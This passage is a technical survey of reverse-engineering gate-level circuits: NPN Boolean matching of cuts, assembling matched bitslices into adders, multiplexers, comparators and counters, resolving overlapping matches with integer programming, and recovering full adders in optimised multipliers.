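Permutation-only matching does separate them. The majority function is symmetric in its inputs, so reordering them leaves 00010111 unchanged and cannot produce 01110001. The eight functions in the table above fall into four P classes, depending on how many inputs are inverted: the carry (none), the borrow (one), the inverted borrow (two) and the inverted carry (three). Subramanyan and colleagues use permutation-only matching to group their cuts.

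Permutation-only matching needs a larger library, with four entries instead of one for this function alone. It can also mistake an adder for a subtractor. If an optimised circuit stores one operand of an addition in inverted form, the adder computes 01110001 from the available wires, and the test classes its carry as a borrow. Conversely, a subtractor built from inverters and an adder, like the comparator in c2670, matches an ordinary full adder if the cut falls after the inverters. The choice of test also affects how many full adders a program finds in an optimised multiplier.

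### Functions with more inputs

Matching is fast for cuts of up to six signals. Zhang, Ni and colleagues classified a million six-input functions in less than half a second. But the number of transformations grows even faster than the truth table with each added input.

Most candidates match nothing in a small library, so it helps to reject them quickly. *An Efficient NPN Boolean Matching Algorithm Based on Structural Signature* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) compares the same majority function with one inverted input and a function equivalent to *y* XOR (*x* OR *z*). Both have a satisfy count of 4. In the majority function, every input splits the 1s three to one, whereas in the other function *x* and *z* split them evenly. No reordering or inversion can remove that difference, so the program can reject the match without trying any of them. The full method, which adds information about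 interchangeable inputs, was 172 times faster on average than an earlier algorithm on functions that didn't match, and 4.2 times faster on functions that did. It could handle up to 22 inputs.

Equal signatures don't prove a match, however. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues skip the search for a transformation and put functions with the same set of signatures into the same class. This keeps the running time predictable, but the program may group functions that are not equivalent. An exact method has to finish with that search, and uses signatures to narrow it.

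Influence is useful for this because inverting an input or the output leaves every influence unchanged, while reordering the inputs reorders the influences in the same way. A program can therefore use influence to work out the order before it knows which inputs to invert. Zhang, Ni and colleagues demonstrate this on a six-input function, a 2:1 multiplexer whose select signal depends on the other four inputs. Those four inputs all have the same cofactor counts. Two of them are interchangeable, which leaves three to arrange and 2³ × 3! = 48 possible transformations. These three have different influences, which settles their order and leaves only the eight choices of inversion.

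On 127,102 functions with 16 inputs, the faster of the two versions took 1,082 seconds, while the best previous exact method took 5,979. This 5.5-fold speedup was its largest. On functions with five or six inputs, the two methods differed little in speed.

A SAT solver offers a way to avoid truth tables. Such a program either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. Lai, Jiang and Wang (2010), in *BooM*, run two of these searches in a loop:

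1. The first search picks a mapping, which pairs each input of one function with an input of the other, inverted or not.
2. The second search looks for an input combination on which the two functions disagree under that mapping. If there is none, the functions match.
3. Otherwise, the program rules out every mapping that would fail on the same combination and returns to step 1. If no mappings remain, the functions don't match.

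In the majority example, the loop might begin by pairing *a* with *a*, *b* with *b* and *c* with *c*, with no inversions. The functions disagree on 001, where the plain majority function gives 0 and the unknown function gives 1. Every mapping that takes 001 to 001 fails for the same reason. Each order of the inputs has exactly one such mapping, so this disagreement eliminates 6 of the 48 possible mappings. With *n* inputs, one disagreement eliminates *n*! mappings. The program then runs the loop again with the output inverted to cover the rest of the NPN transformations.

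Lai and colleagues tested the method on 717 functions with 10 to 39 inputs. A truth table for 39 inputs would have about 550 billion rows. In the worst case, however, the number of rounds can still grow as fast as 2²ⁿ.

*GNN-NPN*, a November 2026 conference paper by Cao, Wang and colleagues, uses machine learning to predict the transformation that takes a function to its canonical form. Each function is represented as a graph of AND gates and inverters, and a graph neural network processes it by passing numbers back and forth along the connections. The network outputs which inputs to invert, how to order the inputs, and whether to invert the output. It was trained on random six-input functions, with a higher reward for transformations that made the truth table, read as a number, smaller.

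On 1,000 random six-input functions, the network's first output reached the canonical form 21% of the time, and a simple local search starting from that output raised the rate to 80%. Because every output is a valid NPN transformation, the method never matches two functions that are not equivalent, but an analyst will miss some components when it fails to match two that are.

Cao and colleagues counted how many classes each method found in functions from the EPFL circuits, where fewer is better. They drew 16 guesses per function and refined them with the local search:

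| Method | 8 inputs | 12 inputs | 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 370,269 | 354,395 | 334,501 |
| Local search alone | 10,301 | 31,088 | 45,344 |
| Best earlier heuristic tested | 7,834 | 26,981 | 39,419 |
| Graph network with local search | 7,829 | 26,512 | 38,939 |
| Exact | 7,829 | 26,495 | over 10 hours |

The 16-input run took about 42 minutes. The comparison leaves out the influence-based method, which had classified a different set of 16-input functions exactly in 18 minutes. That set came from the same circuits but was smaller and used a different kind of cut, so the times aren't directly comparable. Still, the 18-minute result shows that exact classification is sometimes practical at this size. Cao and colleagues tried only one application of their better classification, finding replacements that would improve a circuit, and the results were similar to those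 of the local search alone.

### Don't-cares and several outputs

Sometimes the surrounding circuit never gives a component certain input combinations, or ignores the component's output when they occur. Designers call these combinations don't-cares. For example, four wires that carry a decimal digit never hold the values 10 to 15. A synthesis tool can assign any output to those six values, and it will use whichever outputs save gates. The resulting function may differ from the library entry even though the component behaves correctly in the chip.

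Lai and colleagues handle don't-cares by giving each function a care condition, which is true for the inputs that matter. Their program requires two functions to agree only where both conditions are true. This rule is easy to add to a SAT search but hard to use with canonical forms. Suppose two functions differ in one row of their truth tables, and a third has a don't-care in that row and agrees with both everywhere else. The third matches each of the other two, but they don't match each other, so the functions no longer fall into separate classes with one representative each. An analyst also has to work out the don't-cares from the surrounding logic, because the netlist doesn't list them.

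For components with several outputs, the loosest test, NPNP equivalence, allows reordering and inverting the outputs as well as the inputs. With *n* inputs and *m* outputs, there are 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ × *m*! × *n*! combinations. That is 384 for a full adder, but about 2.5 × 10²⁶ for an 8-bit adder with 16 inputs and nine outputs. Lai, Jiang and Wang (2010) extend their loop to this case in *Boolean Matching of Function Vectors with Strengthened Learning*. The limit on the number of rounds still depends only on the number of inputs, because the input values determine every output.

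Matching the outputs together can also separate the adder from the subtractor. Inverting *a* turns the adder's carry into the subtractor's borrow, but it also inverts the parity output. A test will therefore reject the match if it allows inverted inputs, uses the same input mapping for both outputs and forbids inverted outputs. Full NPNP equivalence allows inverted outputs, so the program can invert the parity output back and the two components match.

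Some modules, like the 8051's arithmetic unit, can add or subtract depending on control signals that Subramanyan and colleagues call side inputs. Their solver searches for a setting of the side inputs under which the candidate produces the same output as the library module for every value of the data inputs. The same logic can therefore match an adder under one setting and a subtractor under another.

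### Identifying a whole design from its cuts

The classes of a circuit's cuts can also serve as a fingerprint. Cruz and Hamlet (2026) used this to test logic locking in *Evaluating the Indistinguishability of Logic Locking using K-Cut Enumeration and Boolean Matching*. Locking adds gates that depend on a secret key, so that the chip works properly only with the right key. It is also meant to hide the design from the chip's manufacturer. Cruz and Hamlet measured how often they could still tell which known design a locked circuit came from, without the key or a working chip.

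The researchers applied four kinds of lock to the ISCAS-85 benchmarks, with keys of 32, 64 or 128 bits. They resynthesised each locked circuit into simple gates, set aside the gates that seemed to belong to the lock, and listed the cuts of the remaining gates. For each gate they kept up to 20 cuts, preferring those that enclosed the most logic, and recorded their NPN classes. NPN matching suits this task because removing the lock can leave stray inversions behind. They then compared the set of classes with the set for each unlocked benchmark, dividing the number of shared classes by the number of distinct classes across both sets. They identified the locked circuit as the benchmark with the highest score.

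| Largest cut | Correct identifications | Average similarity to the right design |
|---|---|---|
| 4 signals | 84% | 73% |
| 6 signals | 91% | 54% |
| 8 signals | 92% | 29% |

Small cuts gave the highest similarity but the least accurate identification. Cruz and Hamlet attribute this to there being only 222 four-input classes, so unrelated designs share many of them. Larger functions are more distinctive, but a change to any gate inside one can alter its class, so fewer of them keep their class after locking. The same trade-off applies to a component library. Finding an XOR gate provides little evidence about a circuit, whereas a match with an unusual six-input function provides much more but is harder to obtain.

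The 92% was measured in a setting that was easy in some respects. The reference library contained only the ISCAS-85 designs, and both sides went through the same synthesis steps, without which the cuts could have looked very different. The program still made errors on small circuits with large locks, repeatedly identifying c880 as c432 when c880 had a 128-bit lock made of multiplexers. It also always chose the most similar benchmark, and Cruz and Hamlet had no established threshold for deciding that the right design was not in the library. At eight signals, even correct matches had an average similarity of only 29%.

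## Assembling matched bits into adders, multiplexers, comparators and counters

Boolean matching produces a long list of one-bit functions, such as the majority of three signals or a selection between two. A 32-bit adder appears in this list as dozens of separate entries, mixed in with matches from the rest of the chip. The analyst works out which entries belong together by looking at how they connect. Subramanyan and colleagues automated this step for several kinds of component, and later papers worked on problems they left open, such as the order of the bits.

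### Shared signals and propagated signals

A wide multiplexer consists of one 2:1 multiplexer per bit, all connected to the same select line. The program therefore collects every cut that matches the 2:1 multiplexer function and groups them by select signal. Eight matches with the same select signal become an 8-bit multiplexer. In the 14,291-gate floating-point design, this kind of grouping found 140 multiplexers and 59 decoders (a decoder takes a binary number as input and turns on the output line with that number).

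The program can also group cuts whose functions are missing from the library. If twenty cuts compute the same unfamiliar function and share an input, they are probably slices of one module. An analyst can then study that module by hand, for example by simulating it with random inputs. The module will have tens or hundreds of gates and a regular structure, so it is much easier to understand than the whole netlist.

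When small multiplexers feed one another, a later step joins them into larger ones that are too wide for a single cut, such as 8:1 multiplexers.

The slices of an adder connect through their carries instead, so the program looks for matches in which the output of one slice is an input of another. Subramanyan and colleagues call such a connection a propagated signal. They used it to find 37 adders and subtractors and 10 parity trees in the floating-point design. A parity tree combines many bits to test whether an odd number of them are 1.

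Suppose a netlist contains four of the nine-NAND full adders in a row. Its inputs are w1 to w9 and its gates are n1 to n36, numbered in no useful order. Matching finds four sets of three signals from which one gate computes the majority and another computes the parity:

| Inputs | Majority (carry) | Parity (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| n9, w1, w8 | n31 | n3 |
| w6, w9, n14 | n27 | n35 |
| w2, w5, w7 | n9 | n22 |
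| w3, w4, n31 | n14 | n18 |

Only the third row has no carry among its inputs, so it is the lowest bit. Its carry, n9, is an input in the first row. That row's carry, n31, leads to the fourth row, and n14 leads from there to the second. The sum bits from lowest to highest are therefore n22, n3, n18 and n35, and n27 is the final carry. The whole circuit computes:

(w2 + w5 + w7) + 2(w1 + w8) + 4(w3 + w4) + 8(w6 + w9)

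With all nine inputs at 1, the result is 3 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31, which is 15 + 15 plus a carry-in of 1.

The chain gives the order of the columns but doesn't show which bits belong to which of the two numbers being added. Either w1 or w8 could belong to the first number, and any of w2, w5 and w7 could be the carry-in. There are 3 × 2⁴ = 48 ways to label the inputs, and the circuit adds correctly under all of them. To choose among them, the analyst has to look outside the adder, for instance at which registers supply the inputs.

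A program that looks only for majority functions can also miss the adder's lowest bit. If the adder has no carry-in, a synthesis tool can build the lowest column as a half adder, whose carry is an AND function. The program would then report a three-bit adder with a carry-in. Arithmetic is easier to locate in FPGAs (chips that users can reprogram) because synthesis tools often build it on special carry chains. In *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, Narayanan, Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues use those chains to find multi-bit components.

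### From components to words

Once the program has assembled a component, it treats the component's multi-bit inputs and outputs as words, which are groups of signals that each represent one value. It then follows each word through the surrounding gates to find more words. This method comes from an earlier conference paper, *WordRev* (2013).

The program first finds possible targets for a word by grouping the gates it feeds by type and by the input that receives the word's bit. It then checks each target by simulating the gates with symbols as well as 0s and 1s. *D* stands for a bit of the word, which could be 0 or 1, and *X* stands for an unknown signal. The program sets every bit of the word to *D*, tries fixed values on up to three control wires at a time, and sets everything else to *X*. A target is confirmed if every one of its bits comes out as *D* or its inverse.

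In a 2:1 multiplexer with *a* = *D*, *b* = *X* and *s* = 1, the gate for *a* computes *D* AND 1 = *D*, and the gate for *b* computes *X* AND 0 = 0. The output is *D* OR 0 = *D*, so a single simulation shows that the word *a* passes through whenever *s* is 1, for every value of *a* and *b*.

### Equality and less-than comparators

An equality comparator is well suited to this kind of assembly. It tests each pair of bits with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs match, and can combine the results with AND gates in any order. If the one-bit tests survive synthesis, the program only has to find XNOR matches that feed a tree of ANDs.

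Less-than comparators are harder to assemble. Subramanyan and colleagues' program could match the repeated bitslices in these circuits but couldn't assemble them, because the slices had no clean pattern of connections.

The arithmetic suggests why. A circuit can compare two numbers by splitting each into an upper and a lower half. The first number is smaller if its upper half is smaller, or if the upper halves are equal and its lower half is smaller:

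less = less(upper) OR (equal(upper) AND less(lower))

For example, 0110 is less than 0111 because the upper halves are equal and the lower half 10 is less than 11. Each stage needs two results from the upper half but only one from the lower half, so the halves aren't interchangeable. A synthesis tool can also divide the bits in many ways, and each produces a different tree.

A less-than comparator can also work one bit at a time, starting from the lowest bit. Each slice then computes the majority of (NOT *x*), *y* and the result so far, which is the borrow function of a subtractor. The program can easily follow this chain of slices, but the chain looks like a subtractor without its difference outputs.

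### Counters

A counter's next value depends on its current one, so the program has to look at flip-flops as well as gates. Testing every possible set of flip-flops would take far too long, so Subramanyan and colleagues first use the wiring to find sets that could be counters, then check what each set computes.

For the first step, they build a latch connection graph. Its nodes are the circuit's storage elements, and an arrow runs from one to another if a path through gates alone leads from the first one's output to the second one's input. In a counter, each bit flips when all the lower bits are 1, so it depends on itself and on every lower bit, but not on any higher bit. The program looks for storage elements *v*₁ to *v*ₖ in which *v*ᵢ has an arrow to *v*ⱼ exactly when *i* ≤ *j*. A four-bit counter has these arrows:

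| From | To v1 | To v2 | To v3 | To v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| v2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| v3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| v4 | no | no | no | yes |

This pattern gives the order of the bits, but it doesn't prove that the circuit counts, because any circuit in which each bit depends on itself and all the lower bits has the same graph.

The second step compares each bit's logic with the behaviour of a counter. Most counters also have control signals. Let *r* be the condition that resets the counter to 0, *s* the condition that sets its bits to 1, and *e* the condition that lets it count. If *L* is 1 when all the bits below *q*ᵢ are 1, the next value of *q*ᵢ is:

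```
   (NOT r AND e AND L AND NOT qi)        change from 0 to 1
OR (NOT r AND e AND NOT L AND qi)        stay at 1 while counting
OR (NOT r AND NOT e AND qi)              hold while not counting
OR s                                     set to 1
```

The analyst doesn't know *r*, *s* or *e*, and each could be a complicated function of signals elsewhere in the chip. The program avoids having to find them by fixing the values of the counter's own bits. The function that remains after such a restriction is a cofactor, and it contains only the three unknown conditions:

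| Lower bits | Bit *i* | Remaining function |
|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 0 | (NOT *r* AND *e*) OR *s* |
| all 1 | 1 | (NOT *r* AND NOT *e*) OR *s* |
| at least one 0 | 1 | NOT *r* OR *s* |

One set of conditions controls the whole counter, so each of these functions must be the same for every bit. A SAT solver checks this, and the program rejects the candidate if any function differs between bits. The third row doesn't apply to the lowest bit, which has no bits below it.

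For example, the third bit of a counter with a reset wire and an enable wire can have the next value NOT *reset* AND (*q*₃ XOR (*enable* AND *q*₁ AND *q*₂)). For this bit, the first row of the table gives NOT *reset* AND *enable*, the second gives NOT *reset* AND NOT *enable*, and the third gives NOT *reset*. If the second bit used a different enable wire, its first two functions would differ from these, and the program would reject the set of bits.

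The published test doesn't cover the case in which a lower bit and bit *i* are both 0. Two flip-flops whose next values are NOT *q*₁ and NAND(*q*₁, *q*₂) pass the test, because they have the right arrows and their cofactors agree, with the functions in the table equal to 1, 0 and 1. Yet the pair goes from 00 to 11 and then back to 00, so it isn't a counter. A fourth cofactor, for the missing case, should equal *s*, and checking it would catch this example.

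The program found five counters in an 8051 microcontroller with 8,164 gates. It also looks for counters that count down, in which each bit flips when all the lower bits are 0. Counters contain few gates, but identifying them can reveal a lot about a design. In an on-chip router, two counters marked the front and back of a queue.

Counter detection was the slowest part of the analysis. On the large system-on-chip, it timed out even after Subramanyan and colleagues removed redundant buffers and inverters. The chip's datasheet listed seven cores, each with its own reset input, so the researchers used the reset wires to divide the netlist and analysed each core separately. Only 176 gates were in more than one part. About 5% of the gates were not in any part, and these probably connected the cores.

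The program uses the same combination of wiring and logic to find two other components with storage, shift registers and small memories. In a shift register, each bit moves to the next position at a clock tick, so the program looks for a chain of storage elements, each with exactly one path to the next. It then checks that they all have the same reset, set and enable conditions. For a small memory, it looks for trees of gates that lead from many storage elements to one output, and checks that each address selects exactly one stored bit. In the floating-point design, it found a memory of 32 words of 32 bits each.

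### Matching modules with control inputs

Grouping repeated slices fails when one block of logic performs several operations, as the 8051's arithmetic unit does. For such blocks, Subramanyan and colleagues take all the logic between two input words and an output word and compare it with a reference module. The block's other inputs are called side inputs.

Let *X* be the data inputs, *Y* the side inputs, *C* the unknown circuit and *R* the reference module. The program asks a solver whether this statement is true:

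there exists *Y* such that, for all *X*, *C*(*X*, *Y*) = *R*(*X*)

The order of "there exists" and "for all" matters. If the side inputs could change with the data, a circuit that only copied its side inputs to its output would match every reference module of the right width, since for each *X* some setting would give the correct output.

A solver can settle the question with the same kind of guess-and-check loop as in Boolean matching, but guessing control values instead of input mappings. Suppose a four-bit unit adds when *y* = 0 and subtracts when *y* = 1, and the reference is a subtractor:

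1. The solver guesses *y* = 0 and looks for data on which the two circuits disagree. With *A* = 0 and *B* = 1, the unit gives 1, but the subtractor gives 15, since 0 − 1 wraps around to 15 in four bits.
2. The solver then considers only settings that give 15 on this data. This leaves *y* = 1.
3. It finds no data on which the unit with *y* = 1 differs from the subtractor, so the match holds for all 256 input combinations.

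Repeating the search with an adder as the reference gives *y* = 0. The analyst then knows both operations and the control value that selects each.

For the 8051, Subramanyan and colleagues took the list of operations and the input width from the processor's published instruction set. They consider a fully general detector hard to write because arithmetic units differ in their operations, widths, and numbers of inputs and control bits. Their program confirmed the documented operations for every possible input, but it searched only for those operations, so it would have missed any undocumented ones.

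A fixed library can also be too rigid. *Template-based circuit understanding* (Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 22-bit counter from a real design that restarts after 3,145,728 steps (2²¹ + 2²⁰). A designer could describe it in fewer than ten lines, but no one would think to put it in a library. It also doesn't fit the wiring pattern for counters, because its top two bits cycle through 00, 01 and 10, so each depends on the other.

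In Gascón and colleagues' method, the analyst writes a template instead of supplying an exact reference. The template specifies which inputs are controls, which form words, and which operations the circuit might perform. The solver then finds the control values and the order of the bits. One of their templates describes a circuit that adds under one control setting and performs a less-than comparison under another. An analyst who already suspects that a circuit contains a less-than comparator can also use this method to identify it without assembling it from slices.

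They tested the method on 40 matching problems, half of which had a solution. Their best solver finished 37 of them within an hour each. Of three general-purpose solvers for formulas with "there exists" and "for all", one solved three problems and the other two solved none. One of those two was DepQBF, which Subramanyan and colleagues had used in their own program.

### Finding the order of the inputs

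The search is hard partly because the netlist doesn't show the order of a word's bits. Eight bits have 40,320 possible orders, and 32 bits have about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Li, Wasson and Seshia (2012), in *Reverse engineering circuits using behavioral pattern mining*, recorded the inputs and outputs of the unknown circuit and of a reference component, then searched the recordings for patterns that showed which signals corresponded. Their method requires the subcircuit to be separated from the netlist first.

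Gascón and colleagues reduce the number of orders by counting how many outputs each input can affect. In a four-bit adder, the lowest bit of either number can affect all four sum bits and the final carry, while the highest can affect only the top sum bit and the carry. An input that affects only two outputs of the unknown circuit therefore can't be the lowest bit of either number. Setting the control inputs can remove such effects but not add any, so the rule still holds for circuits that perform several operations. Many problems that had timed out after an hour became solvable with this information.

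Another approach is to turn on one or two inputs at a time. Soeken, Sterin and colleagues (2015), in *Simulation Graphs for Reverse Engineering*, explain how this reveals the order of an adder's bits. In the four-bit adder above, turning on w1 alone makes n3 the only output that is 1, and so does turning on w8 alone. These inputs must therefore have the same place value as n3. Turning on both makes n18 the only 1, so n18 is the next bit up. The other columns work the same way:

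| Inputs | Output when one is on | Output when two are on |
|---|---|---|
| w2, w5, w7 | n22 | n3 |
| w1, w8 | n3 | n18 |
| w3, w4 | n18 | n35 |
| w6, w9 | n35 | n27 |

The table gives the same order as the carry chain, without any information about the gates inside. It still can't show which bits belong to which of the two numbers being added, because swapping w1 with w8 never changes the result.

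This reasoning is specific to adders, so Soeken and colleagues generalised it. Their program builds one graph for the library component and another for the unknown block. Each graph has a node for every input, output and test, and each test connects to the inputs it turns on and the outputs that become 1. The program then searches for the component's graph inside the block's graph. This search is subgraph isomorphism, which structural matching also uses, but these graphs record behaviour instead of wiring. Agreement on a few tests doesn't prove a match, so a separate program must then check the candidate on all inputs.

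Soeken and colleagues found 32-bit components in blocks with up to 320 inputs, and every match in their final experiments was correct. Multipliers had produced several wrong matches until the researchers added tests with all inputs but one turned on. However, they generated the blocks themselves and made sure that each component's inputs and outputs were also inputs and outputs of the block. They considered finding such blocks in a real netlist an open problem. When the program also had to allow for stray inverters, it produced no results within an hour, even on 8-bit components.

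The number of control inputs largely determines which method is faster. Soeken and colleagues try every control setting, which works well when there are few. On a small arithmetic unit with two control bits, their program matched one operation in 6.9 seconds, while the method of Gascón and colleagues took 361 seconds. On a benchmark with 34 control bits, Soeken's program timed out after an hour, while Gascón's method took 35.5 seconds.

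An unknown bit order can also hide what a component does. Without the order, a left shifter and a right shifter can't be told apart, because reversing a number's bits, shifting it right and reversing the bits again has the same effect as shifting it left. The bit order of memories and registers is often hard to determine too. Subramanyan and colleagues could sometimes recover a register's order by tracing a word to it from an adder, where the carry chain shows the order of the bits.

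Karadağ and colleagues criticise published methods that assume the correspondence between inputs and outputs is known, or that the netlist has already been divided perfectly. Finding the correspondence and dividing the netlist are both difficult and error-prone on a real chip.

### Choosing between overlapping matches

The detection algorithms run independently, so the same gate can appear in several components. In the nine-NAND adder, for example, the sum consists of one XOR whose output feeds another, so a program with XOR in its library could report a small parity tree inside every full adder. In the 8051, the logic that reads the memory is made of multiplexers, so its gates are reported both as part of a memory and as separate multiplexers. On larger circuits, the algorithms produced tens of thousands of overlapping components, too many for an analyst to sort through.

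Subramanyan and colleagues choose between overlapping components with integer programming, a standard way to find the best set of yes-or-no choices under given limits. Each component *i* gets a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the final description includes it and 0 if not. If components 3, 8 and 11 all contain the same gate, they add the limit *x*₃ + *x*₈ + *x*₁₁ ≤ 1 to keep at most one of them. They then maximise the number of gates in the chosen components. Alternatively, the analyst can set a target for that number and look for the fewest components that reach it, which may make the description easier to read.

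When two matched components overlap, discarding one of them entirely can waste good matches. Suppose the program finds a 5-bit multiplexer and a memory that share the multiplexer's last two slices. If it keeps the memory and discards the multiplexer, it also loses the three slices outside the overlap. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore let the program divide components such as multiplexers and decoders into slices, though counters and memories must stay whole.

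To put numbers on the example, say that each multiplexer slice has three gates, all five slices share one inverter, and the memory has 40 gates. Let *m* be the choice for the memory, *x*₁ to *x*₅ the choices for the slices, and *x*₀ the choice for the inverter. The problem becomes:

```
maximise     40m + x0 + 3(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5)
subject to   x4 + m ≤ 1      x5 + m ≤ 1
             x0 ≥ x1, x0 ≥ x2, ..., x0 ≥ x5
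             x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 ≥ 2·x0
```

The first line of constraints prevents overlap with the memory. The second keeps the inverter whenever any slice needs it, and the third rules out a multiplexer with only one slice. The whole multiplexer covers 16 gates, and the memory alone covers 40. The best choice keeps the memory and the first three slices, covering 50 gates.

The discarded matches may still be correct. The gates inside the memory do form multiplexers, but the program drops that description because another one covers more gates. Discarding matches reduces the number of covered gates only slightly, but it can remove a small component that matters to the analyst. For this reason, Subramanyan and colleagues reported the components their program found both before and after this step when they tested it on chips with hardware trojans.

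## Recognising adders and multipliers after logic optimisation

An analyst can assemble matched bits into an adder only if the netlist still contains those bits, and synthesis tools often merge them into the surrounding logic. This loss is easy to measure in multipliers, because they consist of hundreds or thousands of small adders and a researcher can work out in advance how many a matching tool should find.

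### The three stages of a multiplier

*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) divides a multiplier into partial products, accumulation and a final adder. The partial products are the rows of the long multiplication, and the simplest designs compute them using only AND gates. Booth encoding reads several bits of one number at a time, which gives fewer rows but more complicated logic.

Accumulation then reduces the rows to two. In a carry-save array, each row of adders passes its carries down to the next row, so carries don't have to travel along a row. Wallace and Dadda trees reduce the rows in fewer layers. The final adder sums the last two rows. It can be a ripple-carry adder, which is a chain of full adders, or a faster design such as a Kogge–Stone or Brent–Kung adder, which computes many carries in parallel.

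A 3-bit multiplier starts with 3 × 3 = 9 partial-product bits and outputs six bits. Each full adder turns three bits into two, which lowers the total by one, and each half adder turns two bits into two, which leaves the total unchanged. The multiplier therefore needs three full adders. By the same count, an *n*-bit carry-save array needs *n*² − 2*n* full adders, which matches Yin and colleagues' formula, (*n* − 1)² − 1. An 8-bit array needs 48 and a 128-bit array needs 16,128. The 16-bit benchmark C6288 has 240 adder cells, of which 224 are full adders by this formula and the other 16 are half adders.

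### How optimisation hides the adders

Before technology mapping, cut enumeration in ABC finds all of these full adders. Yin and colleagues mapped multipliers of up to 128 bits to a 7-nanometre library with 161 cells. On the mapped netlists, ABC found an average of 68.07% of the full adders in carry-save arrays and 69.28% of those in Booth multipliers.

Those percentages count NPN matches, which ignore whether inputs and outputs are inverted. Exact full adders, whose outputs are the plain parity and majority of the same three signals, are much rarer. In the mapped 128-bit array, ABC found 10,942 NPN full adders but about 770 exact ones. In carry-save multipliers optimised with another ABC command, `dch`, it found no exact full adders at any width from 8 to 128 bits.

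The difference matters to people who verify multipliers with algebra. Their programs treat each bit as the number 0 or 1 and start from a polynomial for the multiplier's output. They replace each signal with a polynomial in the signals that feed it, working backwards until only the circuit's inputs remain, and check that the result is the product of the two input numbers. A half adder with inputs *a* and *b* has sum *s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab* and carry *c* = *ab*, so:

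2*c* + *s* = 2*ab* + *a* + *b* − 2*ab* = *a* + *b*

A half adder with inputs *a* and *b* outputs a sum *s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab* and a carry *c* = *ab*, so the *ab* terms cancel in 2*c* + *s*. A program that has identified the half adder can also delete any term containing *s* × *c*, because the sum and carry are never both 1. If the program hasn't identified it, these terms accumulate until the polynomial no longer fits in memory.

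A full adder has a similar equation, in which twice the carry plus the sum equals the total of the three inputs. A full subtractor can pass the same NPN tests, but its difference minus twice its borrow equals *a* − *b* − *c*, so using the adder's equation for it would give a wrong result.

Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, ran four algebraic verifiers on 310 multipliers of 64 bits. They tested each circuit as generated and again after two common ABC optimisation scripts, `resyn3` and `dc2`, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per run.

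| Verifier | Solved as generated | Solved after resyn3 | Solved after dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |

AMulet is affected most because it replaces the final adder with a simpler one before it starts the algebra, which it can't do when optimisation has made the adder's boundary unclear. Even Arisca, which runs several strategies in parallel, fails on 88 of the circuits after `dc2`.

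Optimisation also makes matches overlap. A full adder can be built from two half adders and an OR gate, so both components may match the same logic. mockturtle labels full adders first. If a signal inside one of them also feeds other logic, the program has to duplicate the gates that produce that signal, and the half adder in the duplicate goes unlabelled. Li and colleagues reject such full adders and keep the half adders, much as Chang rejected subcircuits whose internal gates had outside connections. On one benchmark set, this raised the average number of half adders from 1,022 to 1,125 and lowered the number of full adders from 2,395 to 2,343.

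Mistakes at this step can also make the final answer wrong. RevSCA reported some correct multipliers as faulty, and Li and colleagues traced the errors to adder extraction that did not strictly preserve the circuit's function. Chen and colleagues counted nine such false alarms in 256 test runs.

Some algebraic methods don't rely on finding adders. *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs* (Kaufmann and Berthomieu, 2024) rewrites the polynomials that describe the gates until some are linear, like the half adder's equation. This can show that a multiplier is correct, but an analyst who wants a labelled netlist still has to find the components.

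### Rewriting the netlist until the adders reappear

Yin and colleagues' program BoolE tries to recover the structure that logic optimisation obscures. It uses equality saturation, which applies rewrite rules to an expression and keeps every version it produces. An ordinary optimiser replaces the old version each time, so an early rewrite can rule out a better one later.

The versions are stored in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal into classes. Each operation takes whole classes as inputs, so a single AND operation can represent many combinations of equivalent expressions.

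Suppose a netlist computes *y* = (*a* AND *b*) AND *c*. The e-graph starts with a class for each input, one for *a* AND *b*, and one for *y*. AND is associative, so *y* also equals *a* AND (*b* AND *c*). The program adds this version to *y*'s class and creates a new class for *b* AND *c*. If the netlist also computes *b* XOR *c*, the two signals form a half adder. Cut enumeration could not have found this half adder, because no wire in the netlist carries *b* AND *c*.

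BoolE works in four steps:

1. It converts the netlist to AND gates and inverters and loads it into an e-graph.
2. It applies 68 general laws of Boolean algebra for ten rounds, then applies more than 100 rules that recognise three-input majority and parity functions for three rounds. One of them turns (*a* OR (*b* AND *c*)) AND (*b* OR *c*) into the majority of *a*, *b* and *c*.
3. It looks for a majority and a parity with exactly the same inputs. For each such pair it adds a full-adder node, along with two helper operations that pick out the carry and the sum, because operations in a standard e-graph have only one output.
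4. It extracts a netlist by choosing one version from each class, aiming for as many exact full adders as possible. It counts shared logic once and keeps a full adder's two outputs together.

Every rule preserves the function, so the extracted netlist is equivalent to the original and its full adders are genuine. After mapping, ABC found one of the three full adders in the 3-bit multiplier, and BoolE found a second.

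The drawback is that the e-graph can grow quickly. *Cut Tracing with E-Graphs for Boolean FHE Circuit Synthesis* (2025) describes a full adder whose e-graph grew from 10 nodes to 63 in two rounds of rewriting and still did not contain the known version that needs only one AND gate. To limit this growth, Yin and colleagues cap the number of rounds, delete nodes that differ only in input order, and use a shorter, hand-pruned rule list for large circuits. Rewriting the mapped 128-bit array, which had 191,863 nodes, took 50 minutes on a server with a terabyte of memory.

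| Method | Carry-save arrays | Booth multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| BoolE | 93.48% | 84.81% |
| Cut enumeration in ABC | 68.07% | 69.28% |
| Gamora | 63.81% | 66.68% |

The table gives the average share of NPN full adders found after mapping. Gamora is a graph neural network trained on adders that ABC had labelled. At 128 bits, BoolE recovered 14,713 of the 16,128 full adders in the carry-save array, but only 3,418, or 21% of the array's full adders, were exact. That is over four times as many as ABC found, but algebraic verification needs exact adders, and BoolE did not recover them for most of the array.

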